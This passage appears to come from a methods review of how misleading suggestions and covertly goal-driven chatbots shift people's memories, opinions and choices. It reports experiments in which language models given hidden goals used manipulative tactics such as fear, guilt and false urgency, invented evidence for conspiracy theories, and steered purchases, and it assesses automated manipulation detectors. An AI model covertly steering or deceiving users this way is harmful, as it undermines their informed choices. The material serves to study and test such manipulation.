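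| What the person later said about the detail | Accepted the suggestion (Yield) | Changed the answer after criticism (Shift) |
|---|---|---|
| It was in the story | 78% | 22% |
| I don't know | 29% | 45% |
| It was not in the story | 10% | 23% |

People usually accepted a suggested detail when they thought it came from the story, but they also accepted one in ten of the details they knew were not in it. Among people who were not warned, that figure was 21 per cent with the standard questions and 7 per cent with the milder ones. In a companion study that also compared the two sets of questions, Polczyk, Szpitalak and colleagues (2024) found figures as high as 34 per cent. Blunt questions apparently lead people to give more answers they know are unsupported, which is another reason to test a chatbot with questions like those it asks.

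These percentages do not show what share of yielding is compliance, because that also depends on how many questions fall in each row. Suppose a participant later places 3 of the 15 false details in the story, is unsure about 3 and knows that the other 9 were not there. At the rates in the table, this person would accept about 2.3, 0.9 and 0.9 of them, respectively. More than a fifth of the yielding would come from details the person knew were not in the story, even though the person would accept only 10 per cent of such details.

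The Shift column complicates Mastroberardino and Marucci's conclusion. People changed their answers most often when they did not know whether the detail was in the story. Someone who is unsure and has just heard that several answers were wrong has a fair reason to try a different one, so at least some of these changes are guesses.

Source tests also have weaknesses. Polczyk and colleagues told participants before the test that the study had really been about suggestibility. Some people may then have said a detail came from the questions to avoid looking gullible, and others may have said it came from the story to justify their earlier answers. People can also believe a detail that they know was not in the story. As Polczyk and colleagues point out, participants don't know that the questions contain deliberate errors, and may trust the question more than their own memory. If a shopper remembers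 reading "six months" but thinks the chatbot has newer information, the source test would class her answer as compliance, although her belief has changed.

### A questionnaire on compliance

Researchers can also measure how compliant people are in general and see which suggestibility scores correlate with compliance. The Gudjonsson Compliance Scale has 20 true-or-false statements about avoiding conflict and wanting to please. In *How do omission and commission errors of trait memory distrust relate to...*, Gudjonsson, Giostra and Vagni (2026) gave the scale to 229 Italian-speaking adults, along with the GSS 2 and a questionnaire on how far they distrust their own memories. A week later, the participants freely recalled the GSS 2 story, and the researchers counted the suggested details they included, a measure called delayed suggestibility.

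| Correlation with | Yield 1 | Yield 2 | Shift | Delayed suggestibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.17 | −0.03 |
| Distrust of one's own memory | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

Compliant people gave in more during the interview, especially after criticism, but did not remember more of the false details a week later. Delayed suggestibility did correlate with distrust of memory, so its lack of correlation with compliance is probably not because the measure is too crude, even though people seldom bring up many suggested details unprompted.

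The separation is imperfect. When Gudjonsson and colleagues adjusted for recall, memory distrust and how people had rejected the misleading questions, compliance did help predict delayed suggestibility. The correlation between compliance and Shift is also low, which is odd if Shift is mostly compliance. It was 0.53 in Gudjonsson's original study of 119 adults. The compliance questionnaire relies on people's reports of their own habits, so it may not measure how they behave under pressure from a particular questioner.

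Children show a somewhat different pattern. In the study of 454 Italian children, Gudjonsson and colleagues found that compliance correlated most strongly with Yield 1, at about 0.5, and only weakly with Shift and delayed suggestibility. Delayed suggestibility had a correlation of 0.22 with Yield 1 and only 0.05 with Shift, so how much children changed their answers under criticism barely predicted what they would remember a week later. If the same holds for conversations with a model, a high Shift score would be a poor predictor of lasting belief.

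### Leaving the suggested item out of the test

In the 1978 traffic-sign experiment, participants chose between the sign they had seen and the sign mentioned in the misleading question. Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued in 1985 that such results do not show that memory was damaged. Belli and colleagues illustrate the argument with an example in which slides show a hammer and a later text mentions a screwdriver.

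Suppose 40 of every 100 people remember the hammer. If nobody misleads them, those 40 choose it over the screwdriver and half of the other 60 guess correctly, which makes 70 right answers. In a misled group, the same 40 remember the hammer and choose it. Of the other 60, half remember reading about a screwdriver and choose that. The remaining 30 guess, and 15 of them are right, which makes 55 right answers. The misleading text has lowered the score by 15 points without affecting anyone's memory of the hammer.

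McCloskey and Zaragoza's modified test offers a choice between the hammer and a new item, such as a wrench. Nobody can choose the screwdriver, so people in both groups who have forgotten the hammer have to guess, and both groups score 70. The test rules out compliance, trust in the later source and biased guessing. When McCloskey and Zaragoza used it, the misinformation effect disappeared.

Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985), in *The Fate of Memory*, accepted that memory might be unimpaired but replied that the test may be too insensitive to show whether it is. In the example above, if the text wipes out 10 of the 40 memories, 30 people still remember and half of the other 70 guess correctly, so the misled group gets 65 right. Losing a quarter of the memories lowers the score by only 5 points, and researchers would need about 1,400 answers in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting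 the drop.

Misleading text can slow people's answers even when it doesn't make them less accurate. In *Creating new memories that are quickly accessed and confidently held*, Loftus, Donders and colleagues (1989) measured response times and confidence in 542 people who had seen slides of a burglary. According to Belli and colleagues, people took longer to pick the right item on the modified test if the text had misled them about it. Later experiments did find lower accuracy on the modified test, mostly when the original item was conspicuous and people were tested several days later.

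For covert steering, however, it matters whether the person believes the suggestion, and the modified test shows only whether the original memory has survived. A shopper may pick "six months" over "two years" as the figure on the fact sheet and still be convinced that the cartridge lasts a month. A model could therefore greatly change what she buys without affecting her score on this test.

### Telling people that the later information was wrong

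In a 1990 experiment, Stephen Lindsay told participants before the memory test that the account they had heard after the slides was wrong about the tested details, and that they should not report anything from it. Participants who remembered that a detail came from the account then had good reason to leave it out, whether they wanted to be accurate or to please the experimenter. If they reported it anyway, they had probably mistaken it for something they saw. Participants made such mistakes when they had encountered the account and the slides in similar circumstances, which made the two easy to confuse, but the mistakes largely disappeared when the two were easy to tell apart.

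Belli and colleagues used a gentler version with 72 students. They warned the students that the text had contradicted some of the slides and asked them to write down both versions of a detail if they remembered both. The students recalled 36.8 per cent of the details from the slides that the text had contradicted, and 47.2 per cent of those it had not.

Some of this gap could have come from guessing, since a student who has already written "screwdriver" is less likely to guess another tool. To check, Belli and colleagues repeated the procedure with 36 people who had not seen the critical items. They would have scored 2.8 per cent by guessing on the contradicted items and 7.8 per cent on the others, so guessing could explain up to 5 points of the 10-point gap. When the researchers dropped the items most prone to lucky guesses, and two that hardly anyone recalled, the gap remained, at 36.5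 against 49.0 per cent.

The students also wrote 9.4 per cent of the suggested details twice, to show that they believed they had both read about the item and seen it. Source confusion was at least this common, because a student who thought the screwdriver had appeared only in the slides would have written it once. *Distress reactions and susceptibility to misinformation for an analogue trauma event* (2024) also found source confusion, without any such warning. People were less accurate about misled details than about control details on a source test as well as on recall and recognition tests.

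### An estimate from two instructions

Researchers can also estimate how many people confuse the source by giving two groups opposite instructions. The psychologist Larry Jacoby developed this method, the process dissociation procedure, to separate two ways of recognising something. A former collaborator recalls in *Unpacking the Medial Temporal Lobe* (2025) that Jacoby's idea was to add test items that resembled the studied ones, such as words studied in a different colour, and see whether people could tell them apart. Holliday (1999) applied the method to misinformation in a thesis on children aged five, eight and nine. Some of the children heard the false details, and others produced them in response to hints.

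In a test of a language model, everyone watches the robbery video and has an interview in which the model mentions a car. The researchers then ask a random half to report anything they remember from either the video or the interview. They ask the other half to leave out anything that the model mentioned. Let I be the proportion who report the car under the first instruction, and E the proportion who report it under the second. Two unknowns determine them:

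- R is the probability that a person recollects that the car came from the model.
- A is the probability that a person without that recollection still has the car come to mind and reports it.

Under the first instruction, people report the car if they recollect its source, or if they do not but it comes to mind anyway. Under the second, those who recollect the source leave it out:

I = R + (1 − R)A

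E = (1 − R)A

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves R = I − E. Dividing E by 1 − R gives A = E/(1 − R). If I is 0.50 and E is 0.20, then R is 0.30 and A is 0.20/0.70, or about 0.29.

Some people would report a car even if the model had never mentioned one, so researchers also need a baseline group whose interview leaves it out. *Recognition memory in amnestic-mild cognitive impairment*, which uses the same formulas with coloured words, corrects for false alarms in a similar way. If 5 per cent of the baseline group report a car under each instruction, subtracting that rate gives I = 0.45 and E = 0.15. R is still 0.30, but A falls to about 0.21. Subtraction is only a rough correction, because people who already remember the car do not need to guess. *Animacy enhances recollection but not familiarity*, a study of memory for words, instead fits a multinomial model, which is a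 more elaborate set of equations of the same type.

The usual reading of A assumes that recollecting the source and having the detail come to mind are independent, which Tim Curran and Douglas Hintzman challenged in 1995. The assumption is doubtful here because a detail that the model discussed at length is probably both easier to trace to the model and more likely to come to mind. In the uncorrected example, A describes only the 70 per cent who did not recollect the source. The rate at which the car comes to mind in the whole group is 29 per cent only if recollection and coming to mind are independent. It would be 50 per cent if the car would also have come to mind for all of the other 30 per cent, and 20 per cent if it would have come to mind for none of them.

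Researchers can calculate how many people mistook the suggestion for part of the video by subtracting the baseline for E from E, which does not require the assumption. However, participants must understand and follow the instruction. A very cautious participant may also leave out every doubtful detail, which lowers E and makes R look larger than it is.

Adding a third group that is simply asked what happened in the video would help the method separate compliance from belief. Suppose 35 per cent of this group mention the car. By the uncorrected figures, 20 of those 35 points come from people who have confused the source. Another 30 per cent of the group could have traced the car to the model, and half of them reported it anyway, which accounts for the other 15 points. They may have wanted to please, trusted the model, or not stopped to think where the idea came from. Source confusion would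 explain over half of the reports, and explaining the rest would require another kind of test.

### Delay, a different questioner and payment

Three simpler remedies reduce the pressure to comply without asking about sources. Researchers can wait before asking the questions, have someone else ask them, or pay participants for correct answers.

Testing people a week later should reduce compliance, because they no longer face the model's disapproval. Free recall also helps, because no question mentions the car. But delay also makes it harder to remember where a detail came from. A witness who agreed out of politeness that there was a car may later remember talking about one and mistake that for a memory of the robbery. If the witness still reports the car after a week, this is good evidence that they have internalised the suggestion by then, but not that they believed it during the interview.

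Using a different questioner removes the awkwardness of contradicting the model. Ideally, the questions come from a plain form or from a person who does not know what the model suggested. People may still want to seem consistent or to help the research team, so the questions should not remind them of their earlier answers.

Paying people for accuracy means they lose money if they agree with a wrong suggestion just to be polite. When people bet points in the online traffic-sign experiment, the misinformation effect shrank but did not disappear. However, payment does not correct misplaced trust. A shopper who thinks the chatbot knows more about cartridges than she does will follow it even more closely if a correct answer earns her money.

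### Whether warnings and explanations undo the effect

A warning that some questions are misleading mainly helps people who can tell which ones are. In Polczyk and colleagues' first experiment, such a warning, given before the questions, halved yielding from 14 to 7 per cent on details that people knew were not in the story. When people wrongly placed the detail in the story, yielding fell only from 81 to 76 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

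If a disclosure greatly reduces a steering model's effect, much of that effect was probably deference or politeness. If the disclosure makes no difference, people may already have absorbed the claims as their own knowledge.

Warnings that come after the misinformation can also work. According to Polczyk and colleagues, a 2014 meta-analysis by Hartmut Blank and Céline Launay found such warnings generally effective, though much more so in some experiments than in others. *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* (2026) reports that people endorsed less misinformation in a recognition test after reading that reports of events can contain mistakes and that they should rely on their own memory. But in an experiment by Bain and colleagues (2004), which Polczyk and colleagues describe, a warning reduced the number of changed answers when the interviewer was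 abrupt and increased it when the interviewer was friendly.

In *Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed* (2021), Aileen Oeberst and colleagues used repeated interviews to persuade adults that invented but plausible events had happened in their childhood. Interviewers later explained that people can mistake family stories or photographs for their own memories, and that repeated attempts to remember can create false ones. Participants then gave up most of the false memories and kept most of the true ones.

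Giving up a memory after the explanation does not show that participants had only been complying, because people can drop a sincere belief when they hear a good reason to. The explanation also puts new pressure on participants, who can see that the interviewer now expects them to give something up. The true memories are a useful check on this, because someone who was merely obliging the interviewer would probably have given up some of those too.

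Without such a check, a warning can look more successful than it is. *Debriefing works*, a 2023 study of fake news, scores people on d′, a measure of how well they tell true stories from fake ones. Researchers calculate it by converting the proportions of true and fake stories that people claim to remember into standard scores, then subtracting the score for fake stories from the score for true ones. Suppose people claim to remember 80 per cent of true stories and 40 per cent of fake ones before a warning, and 60 and 20 per cent after it. The warning has halved the false memories, but d′ is 1.09 both times, because people have become more reluctant to say they remember any story and no better at telling true from fake.

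### Opinions without an original event

A video cannot establish what a resident should think of a congestion charge, so researchers cannot use a modified test. They can still adapt the remedies that reduce the pressure to comply.

The most useful check is a later survey that looks unrelated, run under another name, with the question about the charge placed among others on parks, rubbish collection and local taxes. Residents who had only been obliging the model or the researchers have no reason to keep doing so in this survey. Answers may differ from those on the project's own form because time has passed or because someone else seems to be asking. To separate these effects, researchers should also give some residents the unrelated survey on the day of the conversation. Suppose the covert arm is 9 points above the neutral arm on the project's own form, 6 points above it on the unrelated survey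 the same day, and 5 points above it on the unrelated survey a week later. About 3 of the 9 points then depended on who seemed to be asking, and one faded with time. Because hiding the connection between the surveys deceives participants, they should agree beforehand to take part in further surveys and be told of the connection at the end.

Researchers can also measure the demand effect by exaggerating it. They tell a random half of each arm that they expect support for the charge to rise, and the other half that they expect it to fall. If these statements move ratings by only a point in either direction, a wish to please researchers who haven't said what they expect is unlikely to explain a 9-point difference. Economists use the same technique to bound the size of demand effects.

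Costly choices test whether people will act on an opinion. Each resident might receive ten pounds and decide how much to keep and how much to give to a campaign for or against the charge. Being polite now costs money, but some people will still give a little out of politeness, and others who sincerely support the charge will keep the money because they need it. Donations therefore vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the model, so an experiment that relies on them needs more people than one that uses ratings.

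Researchers can pay participants for accuracy only when a question has a correct answer, but many opinions rest on factual beliefs that can be checked. For example, an assistant that favours the charge might lead residents to overestimate how much traffic fell in a city that already has one. Researchers could offer residents a bonus for estimating the fall correctly. If residents in the covert arm still give higher estimates than those in the neutral arm, the model has probably changed what they believe about traffic. This result would not show whether that belief accounts for their support for the charge.

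To help answer this question, the researchers tell residents the true figure and ask about the charge again. Other researchers have similarly issued corrections after AI conversations that promoted conspiracy theories. The best comparison is with residents who learned the true figure without hearing the exaggerated one. If support in the two groups becomes equal, the extra support depended on the exaggeration. If support stays higher in the misled group, its members may have retained other arguments from the conversation, or the false figure may still be affecting their judgement. Because a correction from the researchers brings back the demand effect, the follow-up question should also go in the unrelated survey.

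### Forgetting which ideas came from the AI

A source test for opinions would ask residents to list their reasons for supporting the charge and say which ones came from the assistant. However, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI Memory Gap* that people are poor at remembering what an AI contributed. They asked 184 British and American adults to think of five solutions to each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then write a sentence about each solution. A chatbot helped with half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, participants saw their sentences again, mixed with 20 that they had not written, and said whether they had produced each idea and each sentence alone or with AI support.

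| Idea | Sentence | Correct about where the idea came from |
|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92% |
| With AI | Own | 38% |
| Own | With AI | 64% |
| With AI | With AI | 79% |

Participants chose between two answers, so random guessing would have been right half the time. When they had AI help with the idea but wrote the sentence alone, they identified the idea's source correctly only 38 per cent of the time. They claimed the other 62 per cent of these ideas as entirely their own. They also overestimated their accuracy about ideas by 12 percentage points.

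The figures reflect inference as well as memory. Participants saw the sentence during the test but not the original idea, so someone who recognised their own style could easily have inferred that the idea was theirs too. Judging the idea's source by the sentence's source gives the right answer only when the two are the same, which is roughly the pattern in the table. For this reason, Zindulka and colleagues fitted a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. But a wrong inference has the same consequence as a lapse of memory for anyone who later has to judge where an idea came from.

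The chatbot in this experiment had no hidden goal, and nobody measured whether participants believed in the solutions. But the result suggests a risk for steering experiments, in which researchers often ask people to explain their views in their own words. Writing the explanation may lead participants to claim the model's arguments as their own. It is safer to have a randomly chosen group of participants write one and to compare them with the rest.

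Mistaking the assistant's arguments for one's own also limits what a late disclosure can achieve. A resident who learns next week that the assistant was promoting the charge can discount the arguments she remembers hearing from it, but she has no reason to reconsider the ones she thinks she came up with herself.

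## Testing a model that gives advice with a hidden goal

The retailer in the water-filter example wants to sell filter A, and a shopper who remembers every fact correctly may still buy it. Experiments on advice therefore measure opinions and choices instead of errors of memory. They usually go like this:

1. Researchers write a goal into the model's instructions and assign participants at random to that model or to a comparison group.
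2. Participants rate their belief in a statement from 0 to 100.
3. They talk to the model for several turns.
4. They rate the same statement again.
5. The researchers offer them a choice with a cost, such as giving up part of their payment to support a campaign.
6. The researchers reveal the goal and correct anything false that the model said.

The final debriefing matters more here than in most psychology experiments, because a participant who leaves before it may keep an opinion the model planted. In Google DeepMind's version, participants watch a video, read a written explanation, and must then take a quiz on the material.

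### A biased conversation against biased cards

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this procedure to test Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Each person did one of three tasks. In the policy task, they considered a proposal of national interest. In the finance task, they divided a hypothetical sum between a stable fund and a risky one. In the health task, they compared two food supplements, one more effective and the other with milder side effects. The researchers invented the funds and the supplements.

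About a third of the participants talked to a model that had a covert goal and instructions to pursue it with manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a model that had a covert goal but no instructions to manipulate. The researchers told this model not to deceive people or make up facts. The remaining participants turned over cards on a screen instead of talking to a model. The cards were also biased. In the finance task, for example, three cards praised the favoured fund and three criticised the other.

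The researchers scored belief change in two ways, depending on where people started. A belief that began neutral or on the model's side counted as "strengthened" if it moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. A belief that began on the other side counted as "flipped" if it crossed the midpoint. These cut-offs discard a lot of information, since a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip but a move from 5 to 45 doesn't count at all. Reporting the average change as well would help.

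Participants then faced two choices. In the first, which cost no money, they could sign a petition or ask to consult a financial or health adviser. In the second, they could donate part of their bonus to a campaign group, invest it in the strategy they had just chosen, or exchange it for a trial of their preferred supplement.

The results are odds ratios, which compare each group that talked to a model with the group that read cards. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. In the finance task, 316 people who talked to the model with manipulative instructions strengthened their belief and 328 did not, so the odds were 316/328, or 0.96. Among the card readers, 99 did and 489 did not, so the odds were 0.20. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 4.76.

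A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means the cards did better. For the ratio of 4.76, the shares of people who strengthened their belief were 49 and 17 per cent, so the first share was just under three times the second, not 4.76 times. In the table, a dagger marks ratios whose 95 per cent confidence interval excludes 1.

| Outcome | Model's instructions | Policy | Finance | Health |
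|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | Goal and tactics | 1.46† | 4.76† | 1.04 |
| | Goal only | 1.39† | 3.53† | 0.73† |
| Flipped belief | Goal and tactics | 2.10† | 3.44† | 1.42† |
| | Goal only | 1.83† | 3.05† | 0.79 |
| Petition or adviser | Goal and tactics | 1.34† | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| | Goal only | 1.25† | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Money | Goal and tactics | 1.25 | 1.52† | 1.16 |
| | Goal only | 1.25 | 1.38† | 1.02 |

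Whether the model was more effective in finance or in health depends on the measure. Judged by odds ratios, it appears most effective in finance and least effective in health, and *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the study (King, 2026), reports that it was least effective in health. But an odds ratio depends on the cards as much as on the model, and the health cards were unusually persuasive. They strengthened the beliefs of 58 per cent of the people who could show that outcome, against 17 per cent in finance. The model with manipulative instructions strengthened the beliefs of a larger share of people in health (59 per cent) than in finance (49 per cent). Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that the health cards may have worked well because they looked like reviews from a focus group. Participants also found the model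 repetitive and less knowledgeable in the health task, perhaps because of its safeguards on medical topics.

The money outcome in finance is also ambiguous. People who had talked to the model with manipulative instructions invested their bonus more often than card readers (62 against 52 per cent). But the paper's definition of this outcome includes anyone who invested in their own final strategy, even people who had rejected the model's advice. The difference may only mean that a conversation made people more confident about investing.

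This experiment compares the effect of a biased conversation with that of biased cards, which helps in judging whether a slanted chatbot is more dangerous than a slanted leaflet. It has no neutral arm, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the hidden goal. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that discussing the funds may have helped people engage with the technical details, and an honest conversation could have done that too. The experiment also can't show what concealment added, because it has no disclosed arm. Participants do seem to have missed much of the slant in two of the three tasks. When asked whether the chatbot had given them a balanced and objective perspective, they gave average ratings of 3.5 to 3.7 out of 5 in policy and finance, but only about 2.5 in health.

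The results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so the pooled ratios partly depend on whom the researchers recruited.

### A hidden goal against a neutral assistant

A smaller experiment did include a neutral arm. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people three hypothetical problems each. Half the participants chose purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and half chose how to deal with emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with a close friend. For each problem, the researchers designed one option to be best and three to be harmful in different ways. The harmful purchases, for example, were a product that probably did not exist, one that exceeded the budget, and one with a low starting price but expensive subscription fees.

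Participants rated all four options on a ten-point scale, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One version of GPT-4o was neutral. Another had the hidden goal of promoting a particular harmful option. A third had the same goal and a list of 11 manipulative tactics, such as flattery, false urgency and guilt. The table shows how often people's preferred option changed for the worse or for the better.

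| Change in preferred option | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases, for the worse | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases, for the better | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems, for the worse | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems, for the better | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8 and 62.3 per cent for the first two figures in the table, but the results section and the detailed statistics agree on the lower ones.)

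Switching from one harmful option to another counted as a change for the worse, which may explain part of the high rate in the neutral group. The ratings are easier to interpret. For purchases, the rating of the promoted option rose by 1.5 points with the hidden goal and 0.2 with the neutral assistant, so the goal added about 1.3 points out of ten. The rating of the best option fell by 0.6 points with the hidden goal and rose by 1.0 with the neutral assistant, a difference of 1.6. These differences measure the whole effect of giving the model a goal, which Google DeepMind's experiment could not measure. But no group was told about the goal, so the differences don't isolate the effect of hiding it.

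Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective alone is enough to cause harm, but the instructions for their simpler manipulative model included more than an objective. They awarded the model 100 points for winning someone over to the promoted option and 50 for any other harmful one. They also told it to consider the vulnerabilities associated with the participant's personality before choosing a strategy. A retailer's instruction to favour filter A might well have a smaller effect.

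The PUPPET experiment in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) looks better suited to measuring the effect of a hidden goal, because it has two neutral arms and more participants. The researchers recruited 1,035 adults in the United States and Britain, who each picked an everyday question to ask GPT-4o, such as whether to start investing. Participants rated a related statement before and after a conversation of five to ten exchanges. For the investing question, the statement was that investing more money, even at high risk, is generally beneficial.

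In four of the six conditions, GPT-4o had a hidden goal. The goal was either harmful, such as making the person more dependent on the chatbot, or benign, such as encouraging healthy ways of coping. For each kind of goal, GPT-4o tailored its replies to the person's profile in one condition and kept them generic in the other. The other two conditions were neutral, one tailored and one generic.

On average, people's ratings changed by 15.7 points out of 100. But this figure ignores direction, so if one person moves up 15 points and another moves down 15, their average change is 15 even though their average rating stays the same. It also includes the ordinary variation that occurs when people answer on a slider twice. To show that hidden goals moved beliefs, Shen and colleagues would have to compare the signed change in the hidden-goal conditions with the signed change in the neutral ones, and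 they do not report that comparison.

The closest result is in an appendix, which reports that people whose chatbot had a harmful goal were "twice as likely to shift toward the harmful belief", with an odds ratio of 2.01. The paper does not specify the comparison group. If it was people whose chatbot had a benign goal, the whole difference could have come from benign chatbots pulling people away from the harmful belief, while the harmful ones had no effect. The result is good evidence that the type of goal made a difference, but it does not show whether either type moved people more than a neutral assistant would have. Another appendix compares the conditions only on how accurately models predicted the change.

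The data set is public, so other researchers could make the missing comparison in an afternoon. But it would show the combined effect of a hidden goal and manipulative tactics, because the software offered tactics only to the models with hidden goals, not to the neutral ones. At each turn, the models with hidden goals could use one of three tactics or none.

### Arguing people into a conspiracy theory and out again

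In the experiments described so far, the model's goal concerned products, policies and advice. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether a model can also make people believe things that are probably false. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A fact-checking program rated 91 per cent of these theories false. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory.

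The first study used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed and allowed it to invent evidence. Belief in the conspiracy theory started at about 55 out of 100. It rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when the chatbot argued against it. The second study used the ordinary version of GPT-4o, which promoted conspiracies just as readily, and the changes were similar (up 11.9 points and down 12.9).

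Comparing the two directions isolates the effect of the instructions, because both groups share any effect of simply chatting about a conspiracy theory. The group that heard the case for the theory ended about 26 points above the group that heard the case against it. The studies have no control arm because, Costello and colleagues explain, earlier experiments found almost no change in belief among people who talked to a chatbot about something unrelated. But an unrelated chat, like DeliberationBench's travel chats, is the wrong comparison for a study of hidden goals. A neutral chatbot discussing the theory itself would probably have mentioned the evidence against it. Belief might then have fallen, in which case the rise of 13.6 points understates the effect of the hidden goal.

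These conversations also fall between open persuasion and covert steering. Participants weren't told about the chatbot's instructions, but it argued its side confidently, so they could see which view it was promoting. They couldn't tell that it would have argued the opposite just as readily, or that it was free to make up evidence.

Afterwards, the researchers told everyone who had heard the case for a theory that the chatbot might have used false information. A second chatbot then read the conversation and rebutted its false claims. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. Costello and colleagues say that the correction more than undid the effect, which is true relative to people's starting beliefs. A tougher comparison is with people who heard only the case against the theory. They ended 12 points below their starting level, so the corrected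 group still believed about 6 points more. In the second study the gap was nearly 10 points. Some of the misleading conversation's effect may have survived the correction, or the second chatbot may have been less persuasive because it dealt only with particular claims. Demand effects may also have influenced the final rating, because participants gave it right after the researchers revealed the deception.

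In the third study, GPT-4o had instructions to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The rise in belief shrank to 4.6 points, while the fall in the other group stayed at 11.0. The instruction worked partly because GPT-4o stopped promoting the theory in about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to. In those conversations, belief fell by 14 points on average.

The fourth study tested four models that were among the most advanced at the time. The researchers again allowed the models to invent evidence but left their safeguards in place. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in the theory by 23.2, 20.9 and 16.1 points, respectively. GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only about a fifth of its conversations and mostly argued against it, and belief fell by 14.0 points. A developer can evidently build a model that resists this kind of instruction, although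 the developers of the other three models had not.

This study also asked people to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. The chatbots that argued against a theory cut the share of people who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points. When Claude, Grok and Gemini argued for a theory, that share rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of the three increases was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately find plausible. The study could detect this difference only because it measured both belief and posting, and the posting results alone would have made the models look almost harmless.

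### More tactics, much the same outcomes

It seems natural to expect a model's propensity to use manipulative tactics and its efficacy in changing minds to go together.

Akbulut and colleagues counted eight tactics in the policy conversations: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, turning people against an out-group, casting doubt on other sources of information, casting doubt on the person's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. The model used at least one in 30.3 per cent of its responses when told to use them, and in 8.8 per cent when given only the goal. But 175 of 1,193 people donated money in the first group, and 174 of 1,192 in the second. None of the four outcomes in the policy task differed significantly between these groups.

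Across all three tasks, the two groups differed significantly on 3 of 12 outcomes, namely strengthened beliefs in finance and both measures of belief in health. The manipulative instructions produced more change on all three, so the tactics may sometimes help. However, nobody counted the tactics in the finance and health conversations, so the model may not have used them three times as often there. In the policy task, about 49 per cent of people flipped their belief with the manipulative instructions and 46 per cent without them. The true difference could be as large as nine points, so a modest effect is possible there too.

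Sabour and colleagues similarly found that adding a list of tactics to the hidden goal made almost no difference to how often people's preferences changed for the worse. But each group had only about 40 people, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of ten percentage points. The paper reports how often the model with the list used each tactic, but not how often the model without it did. GPT-4o may have used many of the same tactics without the list, in which case the two groups received nearly the same treatment.

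How often a model lies is also not a very good guide to how much it persuades. In the fourth conspiracy study, 41 per cent of the checkable claims that Claude made for the theories were false, compared with 82 per cent for Grok and 89 per cent for Gemini, yet Claude raised belief the most. Three models that differ in many other ways are too few to show that honesty persuades better. But Costello and colleagues found more direct evidence that a model can mislead without lying much. In the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first study and 11.5 in the second. A model can pick out suggestive facts and omit the context that explains them, much as the shopping assistant did when it dwelt on the cost of filter B's cartridges.

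In Google DeepMind's data, people were less likely to move toward the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged an out-group or cast doubt on other sources. The appeals to fear and guilt did not necessarily backfire, because the model may have used them when someone was already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues also did not correct for the number of correlations they tested.

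A chatbot's choice to use a tactic such as guilt depends on the person it is talking to, so researchers have to randomise tactics to find out what they do. PUPPET wasn't designed for this, but it comes close. At every turn, its software randomly drew three tactics to offer the model, so researchers could compare conversations by which tactics were offered, whether or not the model used them.

Anyone testing a model should score tactics and outcomes separately and not treat a good score on one as evidence about the other. Coders who don't know which arm a conversation comes from should count the tactics in every arm, including the neutral one, since an honest assistant may also warn people about real dangers. Testers should measure outcomes as differences between randomised groups.

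### Detecting manipulative language automatically

Counting tactics by hand in thousands of conversations is slow, so researchers usually have a language model do it. Akbulut and colleagues checked their model against examples labelled by experts, and it was right on 94.8 per cent of the clear cases. On a second set, made up largely of borderline cases, it agreed with ordinary human raters only 57.3 per cent of the time.

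The human raters may have been the ones at fault. When experts labelled a few of the borderline cases, they agreed with the model more than with the ordinary raters, but they agreed very little with either. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, the experts scored 0.15 with the model and −0.05 with the ordinary raters. The gap between 30.3 and 8.8 per cent is probably real, because it is large and the same judge scored both groups. The exact percentages are less reliable, and a comparison between two models with rates of, say, 8 and 10 per cent would be very unreliable.

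Even a detector that recognised every tactic might not reveal how much people had changed their minds. Shen and colleagues took the prompts from four existing systems for judging manipulation, deception and persuasion, and had GPT-4o apply them to all 1,035 conversations. They then correlated the scores with the size of each person's change in belief:

| What the system scores | Correlation with size of belief change |
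|---|---|
| Overall persuasiveness (PersuSafety) | 0.137 |
| Any unethical strategy (PersuSafety) | −0.023 |
| Manipulation, designed for courtroom dialogue (CLAIM) | 0.039 |
| Truthfulness of an AI agent (AI-LieDar) | 0.007 |
| Manipulation, designed for film dialogue (MentalManip) | −0.022 |

Only the first is statistically distinguishable from zero, and a correlation of 0.137 accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation. Shen and colleagues fairly point out that this doesn't make the systems useless, since their designers meant them to recognise language, not to predict its effects. The test was also hard, because the size of a change includes movement away from the model's goal, and nobody can predict random variation in slider responses from a transcript.

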